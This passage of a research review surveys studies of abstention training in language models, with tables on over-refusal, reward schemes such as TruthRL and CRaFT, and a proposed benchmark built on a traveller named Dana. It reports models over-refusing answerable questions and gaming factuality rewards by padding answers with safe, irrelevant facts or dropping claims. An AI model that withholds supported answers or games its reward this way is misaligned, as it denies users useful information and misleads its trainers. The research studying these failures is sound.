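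Zhu and colleagues trace the over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. One arises when similar questions get opposite labels. For example, a model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in. It gives the same answer for Chicago Rockford International Airport, which is in Rockford, so that question gets the label "I don't know". The model's internal representations of the two questions are nearly identical, so it learns to decline both.

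This conflict especially affects default conclusions. Suppose a training set contains twenty files like Dana's, and one of the travellers fell ill and missed the meeting. The model infers attendance every time, so training replaces its one wrong answer with "I don't know", although nothing in that file distinguishes it from the other nineteen. Training then discourages a sound inference because its conclusion happened to be false.

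The other conflict arises because a model's knowledge shifts during training. A model might start out wrong about how many Scottish league teams have names ending in "United" and later produce the right number, but the label would still be "I don't know". To see how common such shifts are, the researchers briefly trained Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. Its chance of being right rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that chance had been below one half.

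CRaFT uses the same brief training to find questions on which the model is improving, and discards those the model originally got wrong. From the rest, it keeps the right answers about which the model was most certain and the wrong ones about which it was least certain. Compared with plain relabelling, CRaFT reduced errors in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, but it also reduced accuracy in seven, so in most cases it did not restore the lost answers. It scored higher in all eight on the paper's own measure, which is equivalent to the share of correct answers minus *L* times the share of wrong ones, where *L* is the untrained model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones. *L* is about 2 for both tests in the table. With one point for a right answer, CRaFT beats plain relabelling on these tests only if the penalty for a wrong one is more than about 0.9 points.

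*Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later remedy that discards borderline questions of every kind. The method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the model can answer a question, and then keeps only the quarter of the training questions furthest from the probe's dividing line. This removes many misleading labels, such as those from lucky guesses. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a score for answering the questions the model knows rose from 47.0 under R-Tuning to 54.0, while a matching score for abstaining on the others barely changed. But an untrained model instructed to abstain when unsure scored 61.4 for answering, so training still lost some answers that an instruction would have kept.

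The largest loss in these studies is in inference, not recall. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used R-Tuning to train a model on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that contain all the information needed to solve them. The model declined 91.3% of the problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Over-refusal explains only part of this drop, because training on the same factual questions without any "I don't know" labels also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%. The model may therefore have declined many problems that it could no longer solve.

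### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning often rewards only correct answers, which trains models not to abstain. In a 2025 study that used deliberately unanswerable math problems, standard reinforcement training could cut a model's refusals by more than 80%. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. No default assumption can supply a number that a problem leaves out, so models can regain these refusals without losing any useful inference.

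Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. The model writes several responses to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. When a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, a scheme that scores both −1 gives the model nothing to learn from, whereas TruthRL favours the abstentions. If the group also contains a correct answer, training favours that answer most.

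The researchers trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four sets. The table shows average percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without documents retrieved by search.

| Training | With documents: correct | Wrong | No answer | Without documents: correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
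| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

Compared with the untrained model, TruthRL removed most of the errors and, when the model had documents, raised accuracy. A model trained for accuracy is a better baseline for measuring how many correct answers are lost. Against that baseline, TruthRL with documents gave about 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. That is a net gain even if each error loses only half the points that a correct answer earns. TruthRL also did not harm the model's performance in mathematics. On GSM8K, the TruthRL model declined only 2.7% of problems and got 84.6% right.

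Changing the reward for abstention should make a model more or less cautious. If that reward is *r*, and right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, then an answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so answering pays when

p > (1 + r) / 2

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four values of *r* on four-option medical exam questions. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

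| Reward *r* | Answer if *p* exceeds | Qwen 3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

Neither model abstained when the reward for doing so was −0.5, as expected, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. The results are less favourable when compared with untrained Qwen, which got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong with "I don't know" as a fifth option. Relative to that, training with the highest reward removed about 17 errors and about 17 correct answers per 100 questions. A reward of 0 removed about 10 correct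 answers and hardly any errors. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

How a model behaves before training with a reward can matter more than the reward itself. On a set of harder mathematics problems, Granite never abstained after training with a reward of −0.25, because it had almost never abstained before and training can reinforce only what a model sometimes produces. When the researchers first trained it on relabelled answers, the same reward led it to abstain on 81.2% of the problems.

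### Why answer rates collapse

Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention suggests that rewards do not adjust caution smoothly. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *UCPO* that a fixed reward can make a model abstain too little or too much. They gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value in between for an expression of uncertainty. Suppose that value is 0.5 and the model writes eight responses. If seven are right and one abstains, the average reward is 0.94, so training discourages the abstention, which scored below it. If the other seven are wrong instead, the average is 0.06, so training strongly favours the abstention, possibly before the model has found a correct solution.

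In mathematics training, Qwen3 8B solved most of the problems and its abstention rate stayed near 0%. Llama 3.1 8B solved few, and its abstention rate rose to 100% when the reward for uncertainty was 0.5 or more. Because the training method standardises rewards within each group, rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for right, uncertain and wrong responses have the same effect as TruthRL's +1, 0 and −1. The same scheme can therefore work on one set of questions and fail on another. Zeng and colleagues' own method compares right and wrong answers only with each other, and adjusts the credit for abstaining according to the current shares of right, wrong and uncertain responses.

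Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a collapse can silence questions that a model could answer. Let *v* be the model's inclination to answer a question, so that it answers with probability σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If each question had its own *v*, training would change it in proportion to

σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) × [p − (1 − p)L − β(v − v₀)]

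The first part of the bracket is the expected score for answering at a penalty of *L*. The second part is a pull of strength β towards the original inclination *v*₀, which developers add to keep the trained model close to the original. The factor in front of the bracket is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As answers become rare, the model stops learning from rewards and the pull towards its original behaviour also disappears.

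If each question had its own *v* and the pull were weak, the model would keep answering questions it usually gets right, because their brackets would be positive. In a real model, many questions share the same parameters, so if answering loses points on average across the training set, training lowers the inclination to answer all of them. This happens only if average accuracy is below the threshold, *L*/(1 + *L*). Granite's results fit that condition. It got about 47% of the medical questions right without training, and it began to abstain on most of them once the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%.

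Che and colleagues deliberately produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B by training it on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 new questions of the easier kind fell from 1 to at most 0.008. But when forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the harder questions and changed nothing else, the median probability stayed at 1. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

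These mixtures were designed to meet the condition for collapse, and the models used a designated first word to indicate whether they were answering or abstaining. Training that allows abstention in any wording might have different results. TruthRL may have avoided collapse because answering was worthwhile on average for its training questions, especially those with retrieved documents. But if the mechanism operates more widely, models could lose default conclusions. An inclination to answer that is shared across questions does not distinguish a question that a default settles from one that nothing settles, so after enough training questions like "What did Dana present?", a model might also stop answering "Did Dana attend?"

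Standardising the rewards can also change the penalty that a developer chose. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and the eighth is wrong. Standardisation changes the wrong answer's score from −*L* to −√7, or about −2.6, whatever the value of *L*. A right answer in its place would score +√7. When answers are this rare, every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1. A developer who set *L* to 4.5 so that the model would answer only above 82% confidence would instead be training it to answer above 50%.

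Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. With *Y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards calibrated confidence. The weight α must be above 1, because otherwise the model could increase its reward on hard questions by giving a wrong answer and reporting low confidence. A threshold on *c* then determines which answers users see. With this reward, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the test questions and had an accuracy of 94%. The researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so they did not test whether it could state that confidence in words.

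### Better answers or better abstention

Zhang and colleagues also take the decision to abstain out of training, after asking what abstention training improves. A trained model may make fewer errors because it answers more questions correctly or because it is better at choosing which questions to decline. To separate the two, they compare methods at the same coverage *c*, the share of questions answered, and split the risk as follows:

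risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*_ans is the net number of answers training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. *G*_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. Suppose a model originally gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. After training, it declines 300, including 240 it would have got wrong. Among the questions it still answers, training corrects 35 more answers than it makes wrong. That leaves 400 − 240 − 35 = 125 errors in 700 answers, a risk of about 18%.

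The researchers compared TruthRL with confidence thresholds on the original model, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The original model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The equivalent figure was 59.5% for a threshold on the probability of the answer's words, and 84.6% for a threshold on *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. On these tests, TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which questions to decline than a threshold on semantic entropy. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average *G*_ans of 5.1%.

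Their alternative, TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly, then applies a threshold to a separate confidence score. When a probe supplied the score, TAPS's average risk at equal coverage was 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning's, 9.4 lower than UCPO's and 1.5 lower than TruthRL's. TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, and TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models.

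The stronger argument for TAPS is that its caution remains adjustable, so a hospital can set a high threshold and a quiz app a low one with the same model. By contrast, retraining with TruthRL at abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave coverage within 5 points in eight of nine cases. In a separate test, coverage dropped abruptly when the reward rose from −1 to −0.9, then changed little or irregularly. Zhang and colleagues say the answer rates of such models collapse into a "narrow, conservative range". The range was narrow in their tests but not always conservative, since Llama 3.1 8B answered about 90% of TriviaQA. It was wider on one of Wei and colleagues' test sets, where the same three rewards produced abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%.

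Thresholding afterwards can also help keep default conclusions, because TAPS always has a candidate answer, whereas a model trained to abstain may produce only "I don't know". A developer could run the claim test on that answer before withholding it, and so keep "Dana attended" even if its confidence score is mediocre. TAPS does not do this itself, and its scores measure only how likely an answer is to be right. Accuracy training also weakened some of the model's confidence signals, so the researchers had to refit the probe after training.

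### Training on whether the evidence is present

All these methods decide when a model should have abstained by checking whether its answer was right. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, instead check whether the text still contains the evidence. To save memory, some systems discard seemingly unimportant parts of their stored record of a text, which can include the words that answer a question. The researchers removed such words from documents and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. They trained it to answer if at least 80% of every necessary phrase survived and to refuse if less than 30% of any one phrase did, and left out the cases in between.

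Training cut confident wrong answers from 232 to 7 on 366 test examples without the evidence. Where the evidence survived, the trained model gave at least as many correct answers as before in all eight comparisons. With 80% of the text retained, it abstained on 3–10% of answerable questions, depending on the training data and compression method, while an untrained model told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient declined about half. These results come from shortened texts given as ordinary prompts. When the model worked from a compressed memory, training on several compression methods raised correct answers from 4% to 25% on examples with the evidence, which is still a poor result.

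Labels based on evidence don't discourage an inference merely because it turned out false. But this study counts the evidence as present only if verbatim answers to each step of the question survive compression. Suppose Dana's file contained the sentence about her flight and "Dana attended the meeting", and compression removed only the second. The model would be trained to refuse, although a default still supports her attendance. A developer who wants to keep such inferences could use the claim test to set the labels, making refusal the target only when neither the text nor an undefeated default supports an answer.

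### What triggers abstention inside a model

Whether training can target only fabrications depends partly on what a model's internal signals for abstention respond to. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied these signals in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible next token. The researchers subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among all other tokens. A positive difference means the model is inclined to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this difference matched what the model then did.

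The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models carried useful information about answerability, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Switching components of each model off and on identified a small group, typically about 5% of the total, that had the most influence on the margin. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstention tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstention, but amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers.

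Models can over-refuse even when their abstention signals are weak. In the test data, the margin favoured abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions. A small classifier using these components' separate contributions reduced that share to 12.7% and raised decision accuracy by 12.2 points, to 81.4%. These figures imply that unsupported answers fell much less, from about 30% to about 25%, so most of the benefit came from recovering answers that the models would have withheld. The study covers only whether a question is answerable, not whether the classifier would detect a wrong answer to an answerable question.

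A signal for abstention might depend on how familiar a name is instead of how well the evidence supports a claim. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work that found circuits for recognising entities, such as people or places, and linked hallucinations to misfires in those circuits. Familiarity is a reasonable guide for recalled facts, since a model is unlikely to give the correct birthday of someone who wasn't in its training data, but it is a poor guide to what a file supports. Dana's name is unfamiliar to the model, yet the file supports her attendance. If the traveller were a famous executive, the name would be familiar, but the file would still contain nothing about a budget presentation.

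Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the margin. Two of the three datasets supply a text with each question, and in one of these, some questions are unanswerable because a supporting document was removed. The people and places in a question can be equally familiar with or without that document. The margin performed better than chance on every dataset and best on the one with removed documents, where its AUROC was 0.913, which suggests that it is sensitive to the evidence. But none of the datasets has a separate category for questions that a default answers, so the results do not show on which side of the margin "Did Dana attend?" would fall. A direct test would independently vary whether the traveller is famous and whether the file contains the flight alone, the flight and its return, or neither. A signal that tracked support would change with the flight and its return, but not when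 only the name changed.

Changing these internal signals can also affect refusals that have nothing to do with uncertainty. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that making a model more truthful by editing it could also make it more willing to answer harmful requests, because some of the same components carry information about both hallucination and refusal. A developer who edits a model to reduce hallucination therefore needs to recheck its safety refusals, as well as whether it has lost correct answers.

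## Losses in long answers, document-based answers and hypotheses

Over-caution is harder to notice in a long answer than in a short one, because the model can leave out a claim without telling the reader, whereas it declines a short question openly. Researchers look for over-caution by measuring how many claims an answer makes, which points it covers and how often a judge prefers it to another answer. Most of this work uses small open models, so it is better evidence about training methods than about the newest systems.

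### Rewards that short or safe answers can satisfy

To train a model to write accurate long answers, developers usually have other models split each answer into claims and check every claim against web pages. An obvious reward is *precision*, the share of claims that the evidence supports. With F supported claims out of T:

precision = F / T

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct claim has the same precision as an answer with fifty, and is much easier to write. Rewarding precision also affects ordinary answers, because adding a claim raises the expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already there. If the existing claims are 98% likely to be right on average, adding a default conclusion that is 95% likely lowers the expected reward, even if it is what the reader most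 wants to know.

A model can also raise its precision with claims that are safe but irrelevant. In an early experiment, the researchers asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

To discourage both tactics, the researchers added two terms to the reward:

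R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The second term rewards detail. In the third, W is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results over six benchmarks with different weights. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
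|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not reduce the number of supported claims here, but the judge found the answers less useful. Adding the detail term produced the best precision and the worst win rate, because the model filled its answers with general truths that had little to do with the question. The researchers therefore used only precision and preference for their main model.

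Answers can thus become less useful even when precision and claim counts barely change. An older method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision as the main model (67.8%) with nearly as many supported claims (25.7), but its win rate was only 37.8%. Automatic judges produced all these measurements, and the researchers did no human evaluation.

### An all-or-nothing reward

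*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaced the share of correct claims with a single verdict on the whole answer as the reward. A checking model compares the answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The table compares this method with other training methods for Qwen3 8B. The error rate is the share of claims that were wrong, averaged over two sets of long answers. The last column is a preference score from AlpacaEval, a length-adjusted test of general helpfulness.

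| Training | Error rate | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

When the model wrote biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the dropped claims were wrong. The model's average score on ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions stayed about the same (61.6 before training, 62.2 after). This is the clearest evidence that training can remove errors from long answers with little loss, although biographies mostly test recall.

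The method still gives the model an incentive to make fewer claims. An answer with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to pass, has about a 60% chance of passing as a whole, while one with five has a 77% chance. The reward gives no credit for the longer answer's five extra claims. A separate penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour keeps answers informative. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model wrote short, uninformative answers, and its preference score fell.

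Because the checker looks for contradictions, a claim can pass without any support. If the only evidence were Dana's file, both "Dana attended the meeting" and "Dana presented the budget" would pass. Such a reward is less likely to suppress default conclusions than one that requires support, but it does not penalize fabrications when the evidence contains nothing about them.

### Rewards for covering the question

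Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, reward a model for including the particular information that a question calls for. Two language models write a checklist of required and optional points for each question, and a third merges the lists. The researchers then combine three scores:

R = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W

G is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence in the answer, and 0 otherwise. C is the answer's coverage of the checklist, from 0 to 1, with the required points making up 80% of the score. W again records whether a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, except in the last column, which gives the share of creative-writing comparisons that the model won against a fixed opponent.

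| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 | 4.6% |
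| DeepSeek-R1 8B, support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, coverage only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 | 5.8% |

Rewarding support alone cut the DeepSeek model's number of claims and its coverage by more than half, even though the researchers penalised very short answers. They had added that penalty because the model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early runs. The combined reward raised both support and coverage in both models, but support was lower than with the support-only reward, so it reduces the conflict between support and coverage without removing it.

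The combined reward can still discourage default conclusions. The judge is instructed to count a sentence as supported only if the document directly entails it. In an answer whose other sentences are all supported, adding "Dana presumably attended" could therefore change G from 1 to 0 and lower the reward by half a point. If attendance is one of ten required points on the checklist, including it normally adds only 0.4 × 0.08, or about 0.03 points, so the model gets a higher reward by leaving it out. If the answer already contains another unsupported sentence, G is already 0 and the inference doesn't lower the reward. The reward therefore discourages inference most in answers that are otherwise fully supported.

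Other designs limit padding more directly. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a penalty based on how relevant and dense an answer's information is. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference score and a penalty for answers that approach or exceed a maximum length. A length penalty discourages irrelevant facts but does not restore a conclusion the model has left out.

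### Documents that lack an answer and documents that imply it

When a model answers from supplied documents, "the document doesn't say" is the right response about Dana's presentation but an over-refusal about her attendance.

Refusal tests mostly cover cases where the context does not contain the answer. The test in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, uses only such cases, so it cannot detect over-refusal.

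*RefusalBench* also measures unnecessary refusals. It starts with 100 questions that all the leading models tested could answer from a supplied passage. Language models then altered the question or passage in one of 176 ways. Slight alterations leave the question answerable, while stronger ones remove the answer, contradict it or make the question ambiguous, so the model should refuse. The table shows results for some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the version with one passage per question.

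| Model | Refused an answerable question | Answered an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | About 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models that made fewer errors of one kind generally made more of the other, with a correlation of −0.78. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model tested with more reasoning. With up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, its accuracy in refusing rose by less than a percentage point, while its accuracy in answering fell from 57.7% to 56.1%. In a harder version with ten passages per question, GPT-4o attempted only 49 answers, while Amazon's Nova Premier attempted 357. Between 83% and 96% of the answers models gave were relevant and well supported, so most of the loss in useful answers came from refusals.

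These refusal rates are weak evidence about default inference, because most of the published examples of answerable items state the answer or strictly entail it. For example, one passage states that dogs are mammals and that all mammals are warm-blooded, and the question is whether dogs are warm-blooded. A few need a default. In one, official records name Paris as the capital of France and a blog names Lyon. To answer "Paris", as it should, the model must rely on the rule that official records are normally more reliable than blogs.

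In at least one example, a default reading counts as a mistake. The passage reads "The senator phoned the governor before she entered the chamber", and the question is who entered. The expected response is a refusal because "she" could be either woman. But many readers would presume that "she" means the senator, the subject of the sentence, and a model that answered "presumably the senator" would be counted as missing a necessary refusal.

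*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models given unhelpful documents may also refuse questions whose answers they learned in training. This differs from refusing to infer Dana's attendance, because the support the model fails to use is in its memory rather than in the file. A developer who counted both as "over-refusal" would not know whether to improve the search for documents or the model's use of them.

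### Instructions and support scores

Developers can make a model more cautious about documents without training it, either by instructing it to abstain or by blocking answers that score badly on some measure of support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared the two on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models. The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1: how well repeated answers agree (A), how stable the answer is when the question is reworded (P), and what share of the answer's main words appear in the document (C). The system blocks an answer if

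1 − (A + P + C)/3 > 0.55

The instruction led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to decline one of the ten answerable questions, while the score blocked none. But when two sources contradicted each other, the score still let both models answer seven of the ten questions, whereas the instruction stopped GPT-4o-mini from answering any. With ten questions of each kind, one refusal is weak evidence of over-caution.

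The formula shows why the score misses conflicts. If a model gives exactly the same answer every time, A and P are both 1, so the left side is at most 1/3 and the answer passes, whatever the document contains. A model that kept repeating the default conclusion "Dana attended the meeting" would therefore pass both before and after the file mentioned a defeater, such as her plane having turned back.

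### Novelty as a stand-in for hypotheses

A scientific hypothesis goes beyond the evidence, so a method that suppresses unsupported claims might suppress hypotheses too. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, looked for such an effect with three methods:

- *Chain of Verification* has a model draft an answer, write questions that would check it, answer them and then revise the draft.
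- *DoLa*, a form of contrastive decoding, compares the word predictions in a model's final layer with those in an earlier layer and favours words whose scores have risen between the two.
- *Retrieval* adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The researchers measured two kinds of creativity using a programming benchmark, NeoCoder, and a story-writing benchmark, CS4. *Convergent* creativity is solving a problem within its constraints, and *divergent* creativity is producing varied or unusual ideas. The three methods had little effect on convergent creativity. The table shows changes in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

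| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | Up to 12.5% higher for Llama 1B, 2–4% higher for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B, −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | 5–8% higher for Llama 1B and 8B, about 2% higher for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly 0.5–2.5% lower | Up to 8% lower for Llama 1B, 2–3% lower for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

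The researchers also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only on programming. They suggest that checking questions lead a model to explore alternatives, and that DoLa weakens early layers that contribute to unusual ideas. In support of the second suggestion, they found that activity in early layers was the better predictor of whether a program would be unusual. The retrieval result is harder to interpret because the retrieved documents may have been irrelevant. They were technical tutorials, while the programming problems were written as little stories.

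Neither measure of divergent creativity tests whether an inference is justified. For programs, it is the average of

techniques absent from the human solutions / all techniques in the program

where each problem comes with about 30 human solutions. The formula does not require the program to work, so a faulty program can score well for using an odd technique. For stories, the measure multiplies the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique within the story. It rewards unrepetitive wording, whatever the story is about.

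A default conclusion is usually what most people would infer, so it is unlikely to be novel. "Sales fell because the price rose" may be both the best hypothesis about a shop's bad month and the most ordinary one. A method could make a model's stories more varied but its hypotheses worse, or it could remove wild guesses and keep the sound hypotheses. To test a method's effect on hypotheses, researchers would need to give a model observations and have experts judge whether its hypotheses explain them and remain plausible given the evidence against them.

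### How people respond to refusals

People who use these systems may also judge a refusal differently than a benchmark does. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 adults in the United States 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with prepared answers. Some answers were correct and some were deliberately false. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals per person, and two groups saw four. At each frequency, only one group saw a reason for the refusals, either that the system lacked relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.

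Participants rated their satisfaction with every response from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, less so with false ones and least with refusals. Yet they noticed some difference between correct and false answers, since they rated the false ones about 0.8 points less accurate. Bare refusals scored about 1.2 for satisfaction, whether refusals were rare or frequent. Giving a reason for the refusal raised the score to 1.91 when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, refusals with a reason scored only 1.41, and the difference from bare refusals could be due to chance.

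Participants disliked single refusals, but their overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the five groups. However, participants with a strong need for definite answers preferred the system that never refused. Refusing also did not increase trust, since participants did not rate a system's other answers as more accurate when it sometimes refused.

Participants learned which answers were false only at the end and did not have to act on any of them, so these results do not show that people would choose an answer they knew to be false. The questions all had known answers, so every refusal withheld something useful, but participants could not tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Nahar and colleagues warn that training a model on such ratings could teach it to guess. The ratings would favour stating a default conclusion over declining to answer, but they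 would also favour a plausible fabrication.

### An experiment to measure lost default conclusions

None of these studies compares a model's default inferences before and after it learns to abstain. The nearest result comes from Wei and colleagues' test of R-Tuning, after which a model declined most of a set of solvable mathematics problems, but those problems require deduction. A direct test would need matched questions that differ in what the evidence supports. Dana's trip provides one such set:

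| Type | What the file contains | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Her flight, and minutes that list her as present | Did Dana attend? | Yes |
| Default conclusion | Her flight | Did Dana attend? | Presumably yes |
| Rebutted default | Her flight, and her plane's return | Did Dana attend? | Presumably not |
| Undercut default | Her flight, and the travel office's habit of entering "board meeting" for every trip to Oslo | Did Dana attend? | The file doesn't settle it |
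| Fabrication | Her flight | What did Dana present? | The file doesn't say |

Researchers would write a few hundred sets about different subjects and have several people confirm each right answer. The labels should depend on what the file supports, regardless of what later happened. With 300 sets, a difference of ten percentage points between two models on one type of question would be more than twice its standard error.

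Three versions of the same model should then answer every question: the original, one trained to abstain, and one given the same training without any "I don't know" examples. The third is necessary because ordinary training on factual questions can also damage reasoning. If the researchers kept only questions that the original model gets right, as *RefusalBench* does, they would have to collect fresh answers from that model after choosing the questions. Some of its first correct answers would be luck, so it would tend to do worse the second time even without training.

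A model that has learned to abstain will probably answer fewer questions of every type, so a before-and-after comparison would not distinguish general caution from a specific loss of inference. The researchers could separate these effects by setting confidence thresholds on the other two models so that all three answer the same share of the whole set. Suppose each model answers 60% of the set, and the original model declines 25 of every 100 default questions while the model trained to abstain declines 60. If the third model also declines about 25, abstention training has eliminated 35 default conclusions per 100 that an equally cautious threshold would have kept. The researchers should repeat the comparison with several different shares answered, and count "presumably yes" as an answer.

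They should also ask every question again without allowing abstention. Chen, Asai and colleagues did this for recalled facts and found that accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had not lost the answers it withheld. Suppose a model abstained when asked whether Dana attended. If it answered "yes" when it had to choose, and "no" once the file mentioned the plane's return, it could still draw and withdraw the inference, and a developer might recover the lost answers by changing when the model abstains. If it could no longer tell the two files apart, it would need retraining.

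## Stating an inference with its uncertainty or assumptions

An assistant doesn't have to choose between asserting a default conclusion flatly and withholding it. Other answers keep some of the information and still warn the reader:

- a hedge, such as "Dana probably attended the meeting"
- a less specific claim, such as "Dana had business in Oslo that week"
- a stated assumption, such as "Dana presumably attended, unless the trip was cut short"

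### Hedges that match a model's confidence

A hedge is informative only if it varies with something. Yona and colleagues want it to vary with how often the model would contradict its answer if asked again, and call this *faithful uncertainty*. A model that would give the same answer every time should therefore sound sure.

To measure this, Yona and colleagues have a model answer the same question *k* times. The model's confidence in an assertion A is

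conf(A) = 1 − (answers that contradict A) / k

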